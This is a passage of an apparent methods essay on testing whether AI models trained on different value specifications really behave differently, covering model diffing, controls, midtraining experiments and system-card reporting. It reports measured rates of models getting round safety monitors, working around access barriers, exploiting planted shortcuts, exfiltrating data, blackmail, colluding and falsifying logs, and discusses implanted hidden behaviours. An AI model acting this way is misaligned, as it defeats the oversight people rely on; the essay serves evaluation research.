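Other methods compare the models' internal features. Anthropic reports that one comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. Its researchers check a feature by suppressing or amplifying it and seeing whether the model's answers change. They found one feature tied to Chinese government positions in all five repetitions of the method, and one tied to American exceptionalism in four of five. This suggests that the method is fairly stable when repeated on the same models, but the repetitions did not test whether a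 retrained model would have the same features. Anthropic also notes that the method does not establish where a feature came from.

The tool can also show differences that aren't real. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes features that seemed to exist only in a chat model but disappeared when the researchers changed how they trained the comparison tool. How well a method works may also depend on how the developer trained the model. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which used 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours, a method based on differences in weights worked well on models trained on synthetic documents but barely beat the baseline on those trained on transcripts.

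### Agents that write their own prompts

All these methods depend on a fixed set of texts or prompts. Google DeepMind built *diffing agents* that write their own prompts. An agent starts from one of 50 simple prompts and has up to ten turns, in which it can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It looks for a pattern, writes new prompts to test the pattern's limits, and finally reports either one difference or that it found none. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

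The agents found differences that a standard test would be unlikely to cover. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. These examples held up to spot checks, but another model had picked them as the most interesting of nearly 50 findings per pair of models.

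The researchers tested the agents against known answers by planting behaviours with triggers, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agents were better at identifying the behaviours than their triggers. On subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer, agents that could compare two models almost always did better than agents that saw only one. On the Gemma model that assumes a female user, they too found real side effects but missed the intended behaviour.

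The researchers also ran the agents on two copies of the same model, so any difference they reported was false. They describe the false positive rate as generally low. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its feature-based method found no false differences between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

These checks are necessary, but a comparison of specifications also needs a control that compares two models trained on the same specification. A good agent should find true differences even between two runs trained on specification A. The developer needs to know how many it finds and what kind they are.

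### Why the first prompts cannot confirm the finding

The winner's curse affects searches too, because some of the patterns they pick out are strong only by luck. Suppose two models are equally verbose, and the language-model method collects 20 contrasts about verbosity. If either model is equally likely to be the more verbose one in each contrast, there is a 26% chance that one model will be more verbose in at least 13 of the 20, and so pass the 65% threshold. A judge who rereads the same answers will tend to agree, because the imbalance is present in those answers, even though it is unlikely to recur with new prompts. A high acceptance rate on the original prompts is therefore only a check for consistency.

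Agents face the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent compares five answers from each model, and a feature such as a heading appears in half of each model's answers, the chance that all five answers from one model have it and none from the other do is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 500. An agent that could notice any of 500 independent features like this would see at least one such pattern 62% of the time, even if the models were identical. Testing the pattern on new prompts helps, but the agent still decides which results to pursue and when to stop. Google DeepMind expects that using separate agents for discovery and validation would substantially reduce false positives.

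### Discovery first, then confirmation

A developer comparing two specifications can divide the work as follows.

1. Search one set of prompts with any of these methods, comparing A with B and also two runs of A with each other. A difference that turns up in both comparisons is a poor candidate.
2. Write down each remaining hypothesis as a statement of the behaviour, the circumstances and the expected direction, with a rule for counting cases. Then close the list.
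3. Train new runs on both specifications, with new seeds and newly generated data, and collect their answers to fresh prompts. Fresh prompts without new runs would support only the checkpoint claim.
4. Have a judge label the answers in random order, without knowing which variant wrote them or which way the hypothesis points, and have people check a sample from each variant.
5. Compare the averages of the new runs, correct for the number of hypotheses on the closed list, and report the ones that failed.

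The correction in the last step covers only the closed list, even if the search went through thousands of candidates, because the new data weren't used to choose the list. A shorter list also needs fewer training runs. With a two-sided permutation test and Holm's correction, four runs per specification are enough to confirm only one hypothesis, five runs are enough for up to six, and six runs for up to 23. These limits assume that every run on one specification scores above every run on the other.

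The prompts have to cover new scenarios, because ten paraphrases of the scenario that suggested the hypothesis would mostly repeat any chance result it produced. They also have to be prompts on which the behaviour could plausibly occur. The harmful advice that Kempf and colleagues found in the fine-tuned Qwen model appeared on 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), and a test could easily fail to confirm a subtler difference at that frequency. The developer can write more prompts that fit the stated circumstances, but the result then applies only to those circumstances, not to ordinary use.

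## Whether the value specification caused the difference

Several training runs per specification, each on its own generated dataset, can show that recipe B produces fewer unwanted answers than recipe A. They don't establish that the content of the new specification is the reason. The rate could also have fallen because B's training data had longer replies, more replies, or more replies about ethics.

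A developer who only has to decide whether to adopt the revised specification can count the longer replies as part of its effect, because the next dataset will contain them too. But to decide what to write in the next revision, the developer has to separate the effect of the specification's content from the effects of everything else that changed with it. If the longer replies caused the difference, the developer could have generated more data from the old specification instead of revising it.

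The usual method is a *control condition*, an extra variant or test that shares the suspected cause but not the content.

| What else may have changed | Control |
|---|---|
| Length or number of tokens | Datasets cut or padded to the same length |
| Number of worked examples | The same number of examples for each specification |
| Extra training of any kind | Neutral or unrelated documents of the same length |
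| Prominence of the topic | A specification with opposite content on the same topic |
| Overlap between training data and test | Items with no counterpart in the training data |
| Refusing or hedging more, which can mislead a judge | Separate labels for refusals and hedges, checked by people |
| General ability | Tests of knowledge and instruction-following for every variant |
| Awareness of being tested | Items taken from real use alongside obvious tests |
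| Accidents of one generated dataset | New data generated from each document |

### Length, topic, overlap and ability

The amount of training text can change a model's behaviour even when the content stays the same. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AIs that misbehave in a special mode and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice, using a prompt that placed it in that mode, and tested whether it also gave such advice outside the mode. It did so 26% of the time after training on 300 million tokens of documents, and 38% of the time after training on 1.8 billion tokens generated by the same procedure. If the two datasets had come from different specifications, a developer could easily have attributed the 12-point difference to the specifications'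 wording. Some of the difference may be chance, because an earlier model trained on a different sample of 300 million tokens had a rate of 21%.

Very small datasets can also mislead. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), one model did not improve until it was trained on more than about two million tokens. Two equally good specifications would look different if only one yielded enough text to pass such a threshold. The simplest remedy is to cut the larger dataset to match the smaller one. When Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, the results were similar.

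O'Brien and colleagues also tried three sets of documents that kept the special mode but dropped the misbehaviour. AIs in that mode related every question to baking in one set and to the Golden Gate Bridge in another, and in the third the mode changed nothing. Compared with using no documents, these sets reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points and misbehaviour on a wider group of tests by about 13. The documents about misbehaviour reduced them by 32 and 20 points. So documents without any relevant content produced roughly two thirds of the improvement on the wider tests, but less than a third of the improvement on advice. The prompts don't explain the improvement, because using the same prompts without documents brought none. The result may not hold for other models, since documents about safe behaviour worked about as well as those about misbehaviour in a 550-billion-parameter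 model.

A developer can also remove a single rule and check whether the difference remains. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that models trained on a constitution were slower to learn a harmful behaviour that later training rewarded. Leaving the rule against harm out of the constitution produced about the same delay, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

To check for overlap with the test, the developer needs test items that the training data does not cover. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on ordinary text plus stories about AIs in difficult situations. They wrote thousands of stories for each of 2,671 multiple-choice questions, and none for another 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks. Stories about misbehaving AIs raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51% on the first group, but left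 it at 40% on the second. Stories about well-behaved AIs lowered it from 45% to 9% on the first group and from 40% to 6% on the second. Only the improvement clearly extended beyond the situations in the stories. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a model on dilemmas much like those in their test. The model misbehaved less on that test, but did not improve on a separate set of automated tests.

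A single knowledge exam cannot rule out a change in general ability. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models that others had fine-tuned to have particular characters or flaws. Most did well on MMLU, a knowledge exam, but followed instructions less reliably and had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. A commenter objected that this is natural in a model trained to flatter or to write poetically, and need not mean damage. Either way, a developer should know about such a change before crediting a lower rate of unwanted answers to better values.

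### OpenAI's three runs

OpenAI's March 2026 study would probably have reached a different conclusion if it had not included a condition with opposite content. The study examined *midtraining*, a stage between a base model's main training and its fine-tuning. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and a second copy on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs. A third copy skipped midtraining.

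All three then went through the same reasoning training, without safety training, which might have masked the effect. They did not differ significantly on tests of science and programming, so general ability is unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

As expected, the model trained on aligned documents scored best on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, followed by the baseline and then the model trained on misaligned documents. The gaps were smaller on the textbook questions, which are further from the training material.

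By contrast, the aligned and misaligned versions had similar scores on five of the seven chat evaluations, including compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec and deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use. The aligned version did better in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the baseline on all seven.

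In OpenAI's experiment, training on stories of bad behaviour brought similar gains to training on stories of good behaviour, so whether the stories showed good or bad behaviour can't explain most of the gains. Without the misaligned documents, OpenAI could only have compared the model trained on stories of good behaviour with the baseline. That model was ahead or level on every chat evaluation, so the obvious conclusion would have been that stories of good behaviour improve behaviour.

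Let A, M and N be the scores of the aligned, misaligned and baseline versions. If the two sets of documents have equal and opposite content effects, then

content effect = (A − M)/2

shared effect = (A + M)/2 − N.

With invented scores of 78, 78 and 70, the content effect is zero and the shared effect is 8 points. Someone who compared only A with N would attribute all 8 points to the content.

A shared effect has several possible explanations. OpenAI suggests that documents on either side make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training. It also warns that midtraining may have made the models better at recognising tests. A third possibility is that any extra training would have helped, which the comparison can't rule out because the baseline had no substitute for the 340 million tokens. Training a fourth copy on unrelated documents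 would have tested this.

Each condition had only one run, so even the shared effect is uncertain. If the three checkpoints differed only by chance, the baseline would come last one time in three. Agreement across seven evaluations is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single run that happened to produce a generally less careful model could do badly on most of them. Results from Tice and colleagues give the effect some support, since their model trained on misaligned documents also misbehaved less than their baseline after fine-tuning. But they too had one run per condition, and their error bars cover only changes in prompt format.

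The apparent lack of a content effect is uncertain for the same reason. If the spread between runs is 2 points, as assumed earlier, a true difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI does not report the actual spread or set a margin for an equivalence test.

The three versions' average scores on the agentic evaluations, in which models carry out tasks instead of only conversing, were also not significantly different. The aligned version scored highest on tests of colluding with other AIs and falsifying logs, but lowest on one that involved checking long documents.

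### Charter and Coin

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) designed a task that makes the effect of content easier to see. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow the Charter, a list of rules that cover crews' qualifications and whose turn it is but don't mention price. Another describes clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew, which the researchers call Coin. A control set contains the same amount of unrelated text.

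Copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, were each trained on 190 million tokens from one of the sets. All the copies then had the same general instruction training, followed by 8,192 examples of assignments. In the ambiguous examples, following the Charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same crew, so the clerk could have been following either rule. The test used cases where the two rules led to different crews.

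Each cell below gives the percentage of Charter choices, then the percentage of Coin choices. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an answer that the scoring program could not read.

| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour Coin | 2% of examples favour Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
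| Coin | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

After purely ambiguous examples, the models followed their own documents 90% and 92% of the time. The control model already leaned towards Coin, so the Charter documents had the larger effect. They raised Charter choices by 53 points over the control, while the Coin documents raised Coin choices by 37 points.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The Charter model's adherence fell from 90% to 13%, and the Coin model's from 92% to 46%. The Coin model still chose Coin more often than Charter, by 46% to 38%, although Baines and colleagues describe the result as a reversal in both directions.

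Comparison with the control also changes how much the conflicting examples seem to have undone. With 2% of examples favouring the Charter, the control model chose Coin only 9% of the time, so the Coin documents still gave a 37-point advantage, the same as before. The advantage of the Charter documents shrank from 53 points to 8. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the advantage of the Coin documents also shrank, from 37 points to 6, so its persistence in the larger model may be particular to that model or to one run.

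In one cell, a change in general ability could be mistaken for a change in values. When the Coin model's extra examples also favoured Coin, its rate of Coin choices fell from 92% to 62%. The model never chose the Charter, and the scoring program could not read the other 38% of its answers.

The number of worked examples mattered too. About half of the Charter documents applied the rules to a specific case, and the rest only described them. A 12-billion-parameter model followed the Charter 65% of the time after training on the usual mixture and 37% after training on the same amount of description alone, compared with 22% for the control. A comparison of two specifications could therefore show a gap that large just because the generator wrote more worked examples for one of them.

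Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with a single seed, which they list as a limitation. In an appendix, they repeat the final fine-tuning with several seeds, but only for the 12-billion-parameter model with 16 million tokens of Charter documents. Because these repeats reuse the same midtrained checkpoints, they measure random variation from the final fine-tuning but not from midtraining or from writing the documents.

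The control models provide a rough substitute. Four controls based on the 27-billion-parameter model, trained on different amounts of unrelated text, chose the Charter between 26% and 43% of the time after ambiguous examples. Each made 3,000 decisions, so sampling error would account for only about one point. Given this 17-point spread, a ten-point gap between two single runs would mean little, but the 53-point gap is far too large to dismiss as the same kind of variation.

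Baines and colleagues also checked whether documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning, or simply influence its answers directly. They repeated Li and colleagues' cheese experiment on six models, with and without the documents and with and without the fine-tuning. For a trait T, such as a preference for affordable things, they calculated

T(documents and fine-tuning) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

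A positive result means the documents had more effect when fine-tuning followed. The 12 results cover two traits in six models. Seven were significantly positive, one of them only marginally, and the other five were not significant. In three models, the documents about American cheese produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. These intervals also come from single seeds, so they could miss variation between runs, but they suggest the effect depends heavily on the base model.

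### Choosing items on which the specifications disagree

The Charter model that chose the Charter 90% of the time and the one that chose it 13% of the time were almost indistinguishable in conversation. They scored about equally on a multiple-choice quiz about the Charter, recited its rules to a similar extent when asked how they would pick a crew, and gave similar answers to general questions about following a rule or making money. A developer who relied on these questions would have missed the difference of 77 percentage points in how often the models chose the Charter.

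An assignment on which both rules choose the same crew would also have missed it. A comparison of two value specifications therefore needs items where following one document means acting differently from following the other. General tests usually contain few of them. Suppose a revised passage bears on 5% of a test's items and changes behaviour on those by 40 points. The overall gap is then 0.05 × 40, or 2 points. With the paired variance from the running example, detecting it with 80% power would take

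2.80² × 0.1291 / 0.02² ≈ 2,530 items.

If every item concerned the revised passage, and the variants misbehaved on 50% and 10% of them, the same calculation would give about 17 items. That many is too few to cover the passage properly, but a few hundred would be plenty.

Targeted items also help with run-to-run variation, which could easily hide a gap of 2 points. The variation may be larger on a narrow set of items, as it was for the Charter controls, but it would have to be very large to hide a gap of 40 points.

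To build such a set, the developer can write scenarios around each changed passage and ask people who have each read only one of the documents what it requires. Scenarios that get the same answer under both documents go into a separate set. The developer should then try the rest on a control model, because a specification has little room to make a difference on items that the control model always or never gets wrong. Baines and colleagues adjusted the crews' prices until their control model chose each rule about half the time.

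The first version of the task failed because the Charter sometimes left several crews eligible. The models then picked the cheapest, so following the Charter and saving money were partly the same behaviour. The researchers discovered this only by testing the trained models, and now recommend writing simple checks for such problems in advance.

The scenarios on which the documents agree are another control. If B does better on those too, something other than the disputed content has probably changed, such as length or a general tendency to refuse. Subtracting the gap on these items from the gap on the disputed ones gives a better estimate of the content's effect. Del Pinal and colleagues did something similar in their four-constitution experiment. They checked whether each constitution shifted its own ethical outlook more than the others, relative to the shared starting model.

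The items should also measure the behaviour itself, not just task success. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues taught models an invented version of Python. The models got better at solving problems meant to require its new features, but they almost always did so by avoiding those features. The success rate alone would have suggested that the models had adopted them.

### No effect, or no way to see one

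When two models score the same, the content may have had no effect, or the test may have been unable to detect one. Baines and colleagues' data clearly show how a test can miss an effect. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on examples that all followed the Charter but drew on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. On those five rules, the model trained on the Charter documents and the control both scored about 98%, because the examples alone were enough to teach them. On the other two rules, the Charter model scored 53% and the control 19%. Testing only the first five rules would have made the documents appear to have no effect.

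Three kinds of evidence make it more likely that a flat result reflects a true lack of effect:

- The training changed the model somewhere, for instance on questions close to the training documents.
- The test gives different scores to models that are known to differ in the behaviour.
- The difference passes an equivalence test that allows for variation between runs.

OpenAI's study has the first, because the multiple-choice questions separated the three versions. It has part of the second, because scores on most of the chat evaluations rose during reinforcement learning. Those evaluations could therefore detect a change in the model, though not necessarily the kind that stories about well-behaved AIs would cause. The study lacks the third. It is good evidence against expecting a large, consistent improvement from these documents in a model of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a modest content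 effect. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

The same caution applies to revisions that change only the reasons for a rule. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, and found little difference on tests of misalignment and honesty. Following the rules meant behaving the same way whichever reason the model had learned, so these tests could show whether one reason made the model follow the rules more reliably, but not whether it would apply the reasons differently elsewhere. Testing that requires situations that the rules don't cover and where the reasons lead to different choices, as in the original cheese experiment.

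## What a report of improved alignment should contain

Readers know how many times a developer trained each variant, how many judges it tried and whether one dataset was longer than the other only if the developer publishes these details. If it publishes only "specification B improved alignment by 3 points", they cannot tell whether it tested a claim about two checkpoints, two recipes or two documents. Official bodies have begun to publish guidance on reporting tests of language models, but most of it concerns what models can do rather than how they tend to behave.

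### What the official guidance covers

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond what a test covers, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Passages quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) name two sources of variation, sampled answers and the choice of items, and warn that prompt format can add further variation that the analysis doesn't account for. They also suggest that evaluators consider publishing item-level results, and list the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

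The two named sources do not include training. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, and they used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. They use "run" to mean another attempt by a finished model, not a new training run.

A second publication, AI 800-3, followed in February. According to NIST's *New Report*, it distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider set of similar questions. These match the score claim and the checkpoint claim. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

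The most detailed guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government bodies, including those of the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The Network agreed on a list of practices in February (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026) and published fuller guidance in July. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends reporting intervals or standard errors, collecting several answers per item, and using a power calculation to choose the number of items. It also recommends checking a model judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and recording which settings the evaluators tried and discarded. It does not recommend averaging results over several wordings or doing separate training runs. Leaving out training runs is understandable,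 because the Network wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, who usually receive a finished model.

The July guidance also excludes *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A comparison of two value specifications is a propensity evaluation, so a developer can apply this guidance only by analogy. The statistical advice is still useful, but the advice on finding prompts that bring out a model's highest ability is less so, because the developer wants to know how its variants usually behave.

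A developer whose prompts are already fixed should use nearly all its items for the final comparison. The Network, citing a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70% to 80% of the items to refine prompts and the rest for the final result. But if a developer with 500 items kept 125 for the final comparison of A and B, the paired standard error would double from 1.6 to 3.2 points.

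The UK institute also provides Inspect, a software framework for running tests and logging the results. Anthropic notes that Inspect computes standard errors correctly when a model answers each item several times. Those standard errors apply only to the checkpoint tested, however many answers it gives.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes checklist questions for the machine-learning conference, including whether authors report an interval or other measure of uncertainty for every numerical safety claim. Reviewers would flag any claim without one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods, decision rules and expected result relative to a baseline before running a test.

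None of these documents binds developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, though it applies only to companies that sign it. The International Network notes that the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This requirement is still open to interpretation, because reproducibility could mean that another team gets the same score from the same checkpoint, or that a second training run gives the same result.

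### Two system cards from September 2026

Companies publish most of their alignment comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows below give results at the highest reasoning effort.

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
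| Trying to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted shortcut during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, when the model can see a policy on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI's text gives these rates without confidence intervals or the number of attempts. This hardly matters for the largest gaps. With only 100 attempts per model, the 45-point gap between 64% and 19% would have a standard error of about 6 points, so it would still be overwhelming evidence that these two models differ. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the failure rates they rule out depend on the number of attempts. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction.

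The number of attempts matters most for the smallest gap. OpenAI writes that showing the model the confirmation policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes further. The reduction is large for Sol, but Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An unpaired test would need about 30,000 attempts per condition to detect a difference that small with 80% power. One component, the rate of data exfiltration, rose from 4.3% to 4.5%.

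OpenAI is more explicit elsewhere in the card, where it gives 95% intervals for refusals of a fixed set of jailbreaks and says that a decline on one image test is not statistically significant. It also reports about 53% fewer serious misalignment flags for Astra than for Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Such flags were rare, so the 53% figure is less precise than the number of tasks suggests.

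OpenAI also reports that it built two of the alignment tests after Astra's training ended, so Astra could not have trained on them. According to a change log, OpenAI later updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. A difference between the rates in an old card and a new one could therefore come from a change in the test rather than in the model.

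A report should also list every evaluation on which the developer compared the two models. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the card seemed to use only three evaluations to compare how often the two models reasoned about being graded or monitored. This doesn't show that the other results were unfavourable, but such a list would have answered the objection.

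The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and as an improvement over Mythos 5. Reporting the decline so prominently helps readers, but "slight" could mean that the difference is small or that it is uncertain.

One of Anthropic's figures shows how often Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mention a grader while working. The comparison was careful, in that both models attempted the same tasks from 16 training environments and the same judge labelled both. The error bars are 95% confidence intervals, but the caption doesn't specify whether they account for the choice of environments or only for the tasks and answers within them. With only 16 environments, intervals that accounted for that choice could be much wider.

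Anthropic also had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. In its review, the model described the draft as accurate but pointed out that it left out a borderline audit result on sensitive content. Anthropic published the review and explained that it had omitted the result because it was within noise. Being within noise is a weak reason to omit a possible harm, since the test may have been too small to detect it. Reporting the difference and its interval would let readers judge the result themselves.

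Both companies mainly make claims about the models they released, and those claims don't require a second training run. OpenAI also makes a causal claim when it writes that high refusal rates reflect its robustness training. It supports this by taking half of the attacks from an attacking model that it did not use to generate training data. This shows that the robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training, but OpenAI would need a control to separate the effect of that training from everything else that changed between Sol and Astra.

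### What an error bar has to state

An error bar can show one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. In the running example, bars of one standard error would run from 10.5% to 13.5% for variant A and from 7.7% to 10.3% for B. These bars don't overlap, which makes B look clearly better even though the unpaired p-value is 0.12.

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that error bars showing one standard error mislead readers, who treat them as almost certain to contain the true value when the confidence is only about 68%. If two bars of equal length just touch, the p-value is about 0.16 when they show one standard error and about 0.006 when they show 95% intervals. Arawjo found that developers often don't state which type of bar they use. For example, one of Anthropic's labels reads "Error bars computed by bootstrap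 sampling within problems", which specifies neither a standard error nor a confidence level. The research group METR was an exception and clearly labelled its 95% intervals.

Arawjo recommends 95% intervals as the default. A developer comparing two variants should also plot the difference between them with its own interval.

A label also has to state what the calculation resampled. The three intervals below all describe the same 3-point gap between A and B. The first uses the invented item-by-item rates, and the last assumes a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs.

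| Sources of error covered | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 0.2 to 5.8 points |
| Sampled answers and items | −0.1 to 6.1 points |
| Sampled answers, items and training runs | −3.4 to 9.4 points |

All three intervals are correct for some claim. The first excludes zero, so a developer who omitted its label could present B's lead as significant when the evidence supports that lead only on these 500 items.

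A result with a short error bar over seeds isn't necessarily more reliable than one with a long error bar over items. The bar over seeds shows how much a result might vary if the models were retrained and tested on the same items, while the bar over items shows how much it might vary if the same checkpoints were tested on new items.

Chang and colleagues label their intervals in this way. They measured how much more closely two models' refusals correlate when the models share a base model than when they share only the pretraining data. Across all 25 text collections, the difference was 0.173, with an interval of 0.167 to 0.179 over collections. For one collection, it was 0.171, with an interval of 0.160 to 0.183 over prompts. The first interval allows for a different choice of text collections and the second for a different choice of prompts, so the second, though about twice as wide, is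 not a less precise measurement of the same thing.

### Fixing the reading of a result in advance

Chang and colleagues also provide an example of preregistration. Before each experiment, they wrote down a prediction and a rule for interpreting the possible results. An appendix lists the predictions with their outcomes, so readers can separate the tested predictions from patterns the researchers noticed afterwards.

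For specifications A and B, the developer might predict that B's runs will have a lower average rate of unwanted answers than A's. Its reading rule could be to report an improvement if the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely on B's side of zero, and practical equivalence if the 90% interval lies entirely within 2 points of zero. If both conditions hold, it will report an improvement too small to matter. If neither holds, it will report a decline if the 95% interval lies entirely on A's side of zero, and an inconclusive result otherwise.

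The International Network describes a stricter version, in which evaluators draft and approve the report itself before they start working with the model. A developer could do the same by writing every sentence of its report in advance and leaving blanks for the numbers. It would then have to decide what to write if B turned out worse.

### The minimum report

The table below lists what a reader needs to judge a claimed improvement and fills it in for the 12% against 9% example. Where the example left details open, the entries assume that the developer used one wording, had no human labels and named the behaviour beforehand.

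| Entry | What to report | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour, and whether the claim concerns a score, checkpoints, recipes or specifications | B's checkpoint gives fewer unwanted answers than A's on items of this kind |
| Differences between recipes | Everything that changed, including the length and size of the datasets | The specification and the data generated from it; dataset lengths not compared |
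| Training runs | Number per specification, whether each had new data, and how the developer chose which to report | One per specification, none discarded |
| Items | Number, source, groups of related items and answers per item | 500 unrelated items, one answer each |
| Wordings | Number, and whether they are a fixed list or a sample | One |
| Judge | Error rates for each variant, estimated from human labels | Unknown |
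| Result | The difference, its interval and what the interval covers | 3 points (95% interval −0.1 to 6.1, over items and sampled answers) |
| Family of tests | Every behaviour, wording, judge and checkpoint tried | One behaviour, with one judge |
| Same-specification control | Differences between runs trained on the same specification | None |
| Item-level data | Each variant's label on every item | Both failed 20 items, only A failed 40, only B failed 25 and neither failed 415 |

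The strongest sentence these data allow is:

"On 500 items, the judge flagged 9% of answers from B's checkpoint and 12% from A's, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 6.1, over items and sampled answers). With one training run per specification and no human check of the judge, these results do not establish that B's checkpoint or specification is better."

The sentence is cautious but still useful. The interval includes improvements of up to 6 points, so the developer has no reason to abandon specification B, and other researchers can use the item-level counts to plan a larger test.

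Now suppose the developer had trained eight checkpoints per specification, each on newly generated data, and the average gap was again 3 points. With the variances assumed earlier, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.5 to 5.5 points and would also account for variation between training runs. If human labels showed that the judge was about equally accurate for both variants, the developer could write that recipe B produces fewer unwanted answers on items of this kind, at least in the wording it tested. To attribute the difference to the specification's content, the developer would still have to rule out other causes, such as longer training data.

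### Objections to asking for this much

The most obvious objection to this list is its cost, which comes mostly from the two entries that need new work, human labels and the same-specification control. The other eight only require a developer to write down what it already knows. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open which practices they should prioritize. A developer that can afford only one more training run should use it for a second run of specification A, because training accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the example. If it can't afford that run, it can leave the same-specification control blank and make a narrower claim.

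A developer may also want to keep its training data, methods or dangerous test items secret. This is a good reason to withhold a dataset, but it rarely justifies withholding the number of training runs or the width of an interval. For claims that depend on confidential material, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes review by a panel of unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes. Members would serve fixed three-year terms and withdraw from cases involving anyone they had worked with in the past five years. The proposal acknowledges that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies they would review. Its pilot would cover at most five papers per conference cycle. Anthropic has also used Claude Mythos 5 to check a report against confidential records. This check found an omission, but a company's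 own model can't replace an independent reviewer.

If a developer releases test items, later models may train on them and score well without behaving better, so the Network recommends keeping questions or answers private. The developer can instead release one row per item, with an anonymous number, the item's scenario group and each variant's label. For A and B, those 500 rows would let readers recompute the paired test and allow for related items without seeing any text. Checking the judge requires the answers themselves. The Princeton researchers regard published transcripts as essential for evaluating the safety of AI agents. Where publication would spoil the test, the developer could give the transcripts to an outside evaluator and publish a small sample, which it then stops using in the test.

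The hardest objection to answer is that developers will fill in the form without changing how they work. If a checklist asks whether they reported an interval, they can truthfully answer "yes" even if the interval covers only variation across sampled answers. Writing caveats can become a habit too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found in a small audit that alignment papers acknowledge their limitations in prose but rarely quantify the risk that remains. The best protection is to ask for facts that readers can use to check the claim. If the form lists only one training run, readers know that run-to-run variation can't be estimated, whatever the developer claims, and anyone with the 500 rows can recompute the interval. These facts won't expose a developer who hides failed runs or tests, but a dated public plan makes hiding them harder because readers can compare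 the planned runs and tests with those in the report.
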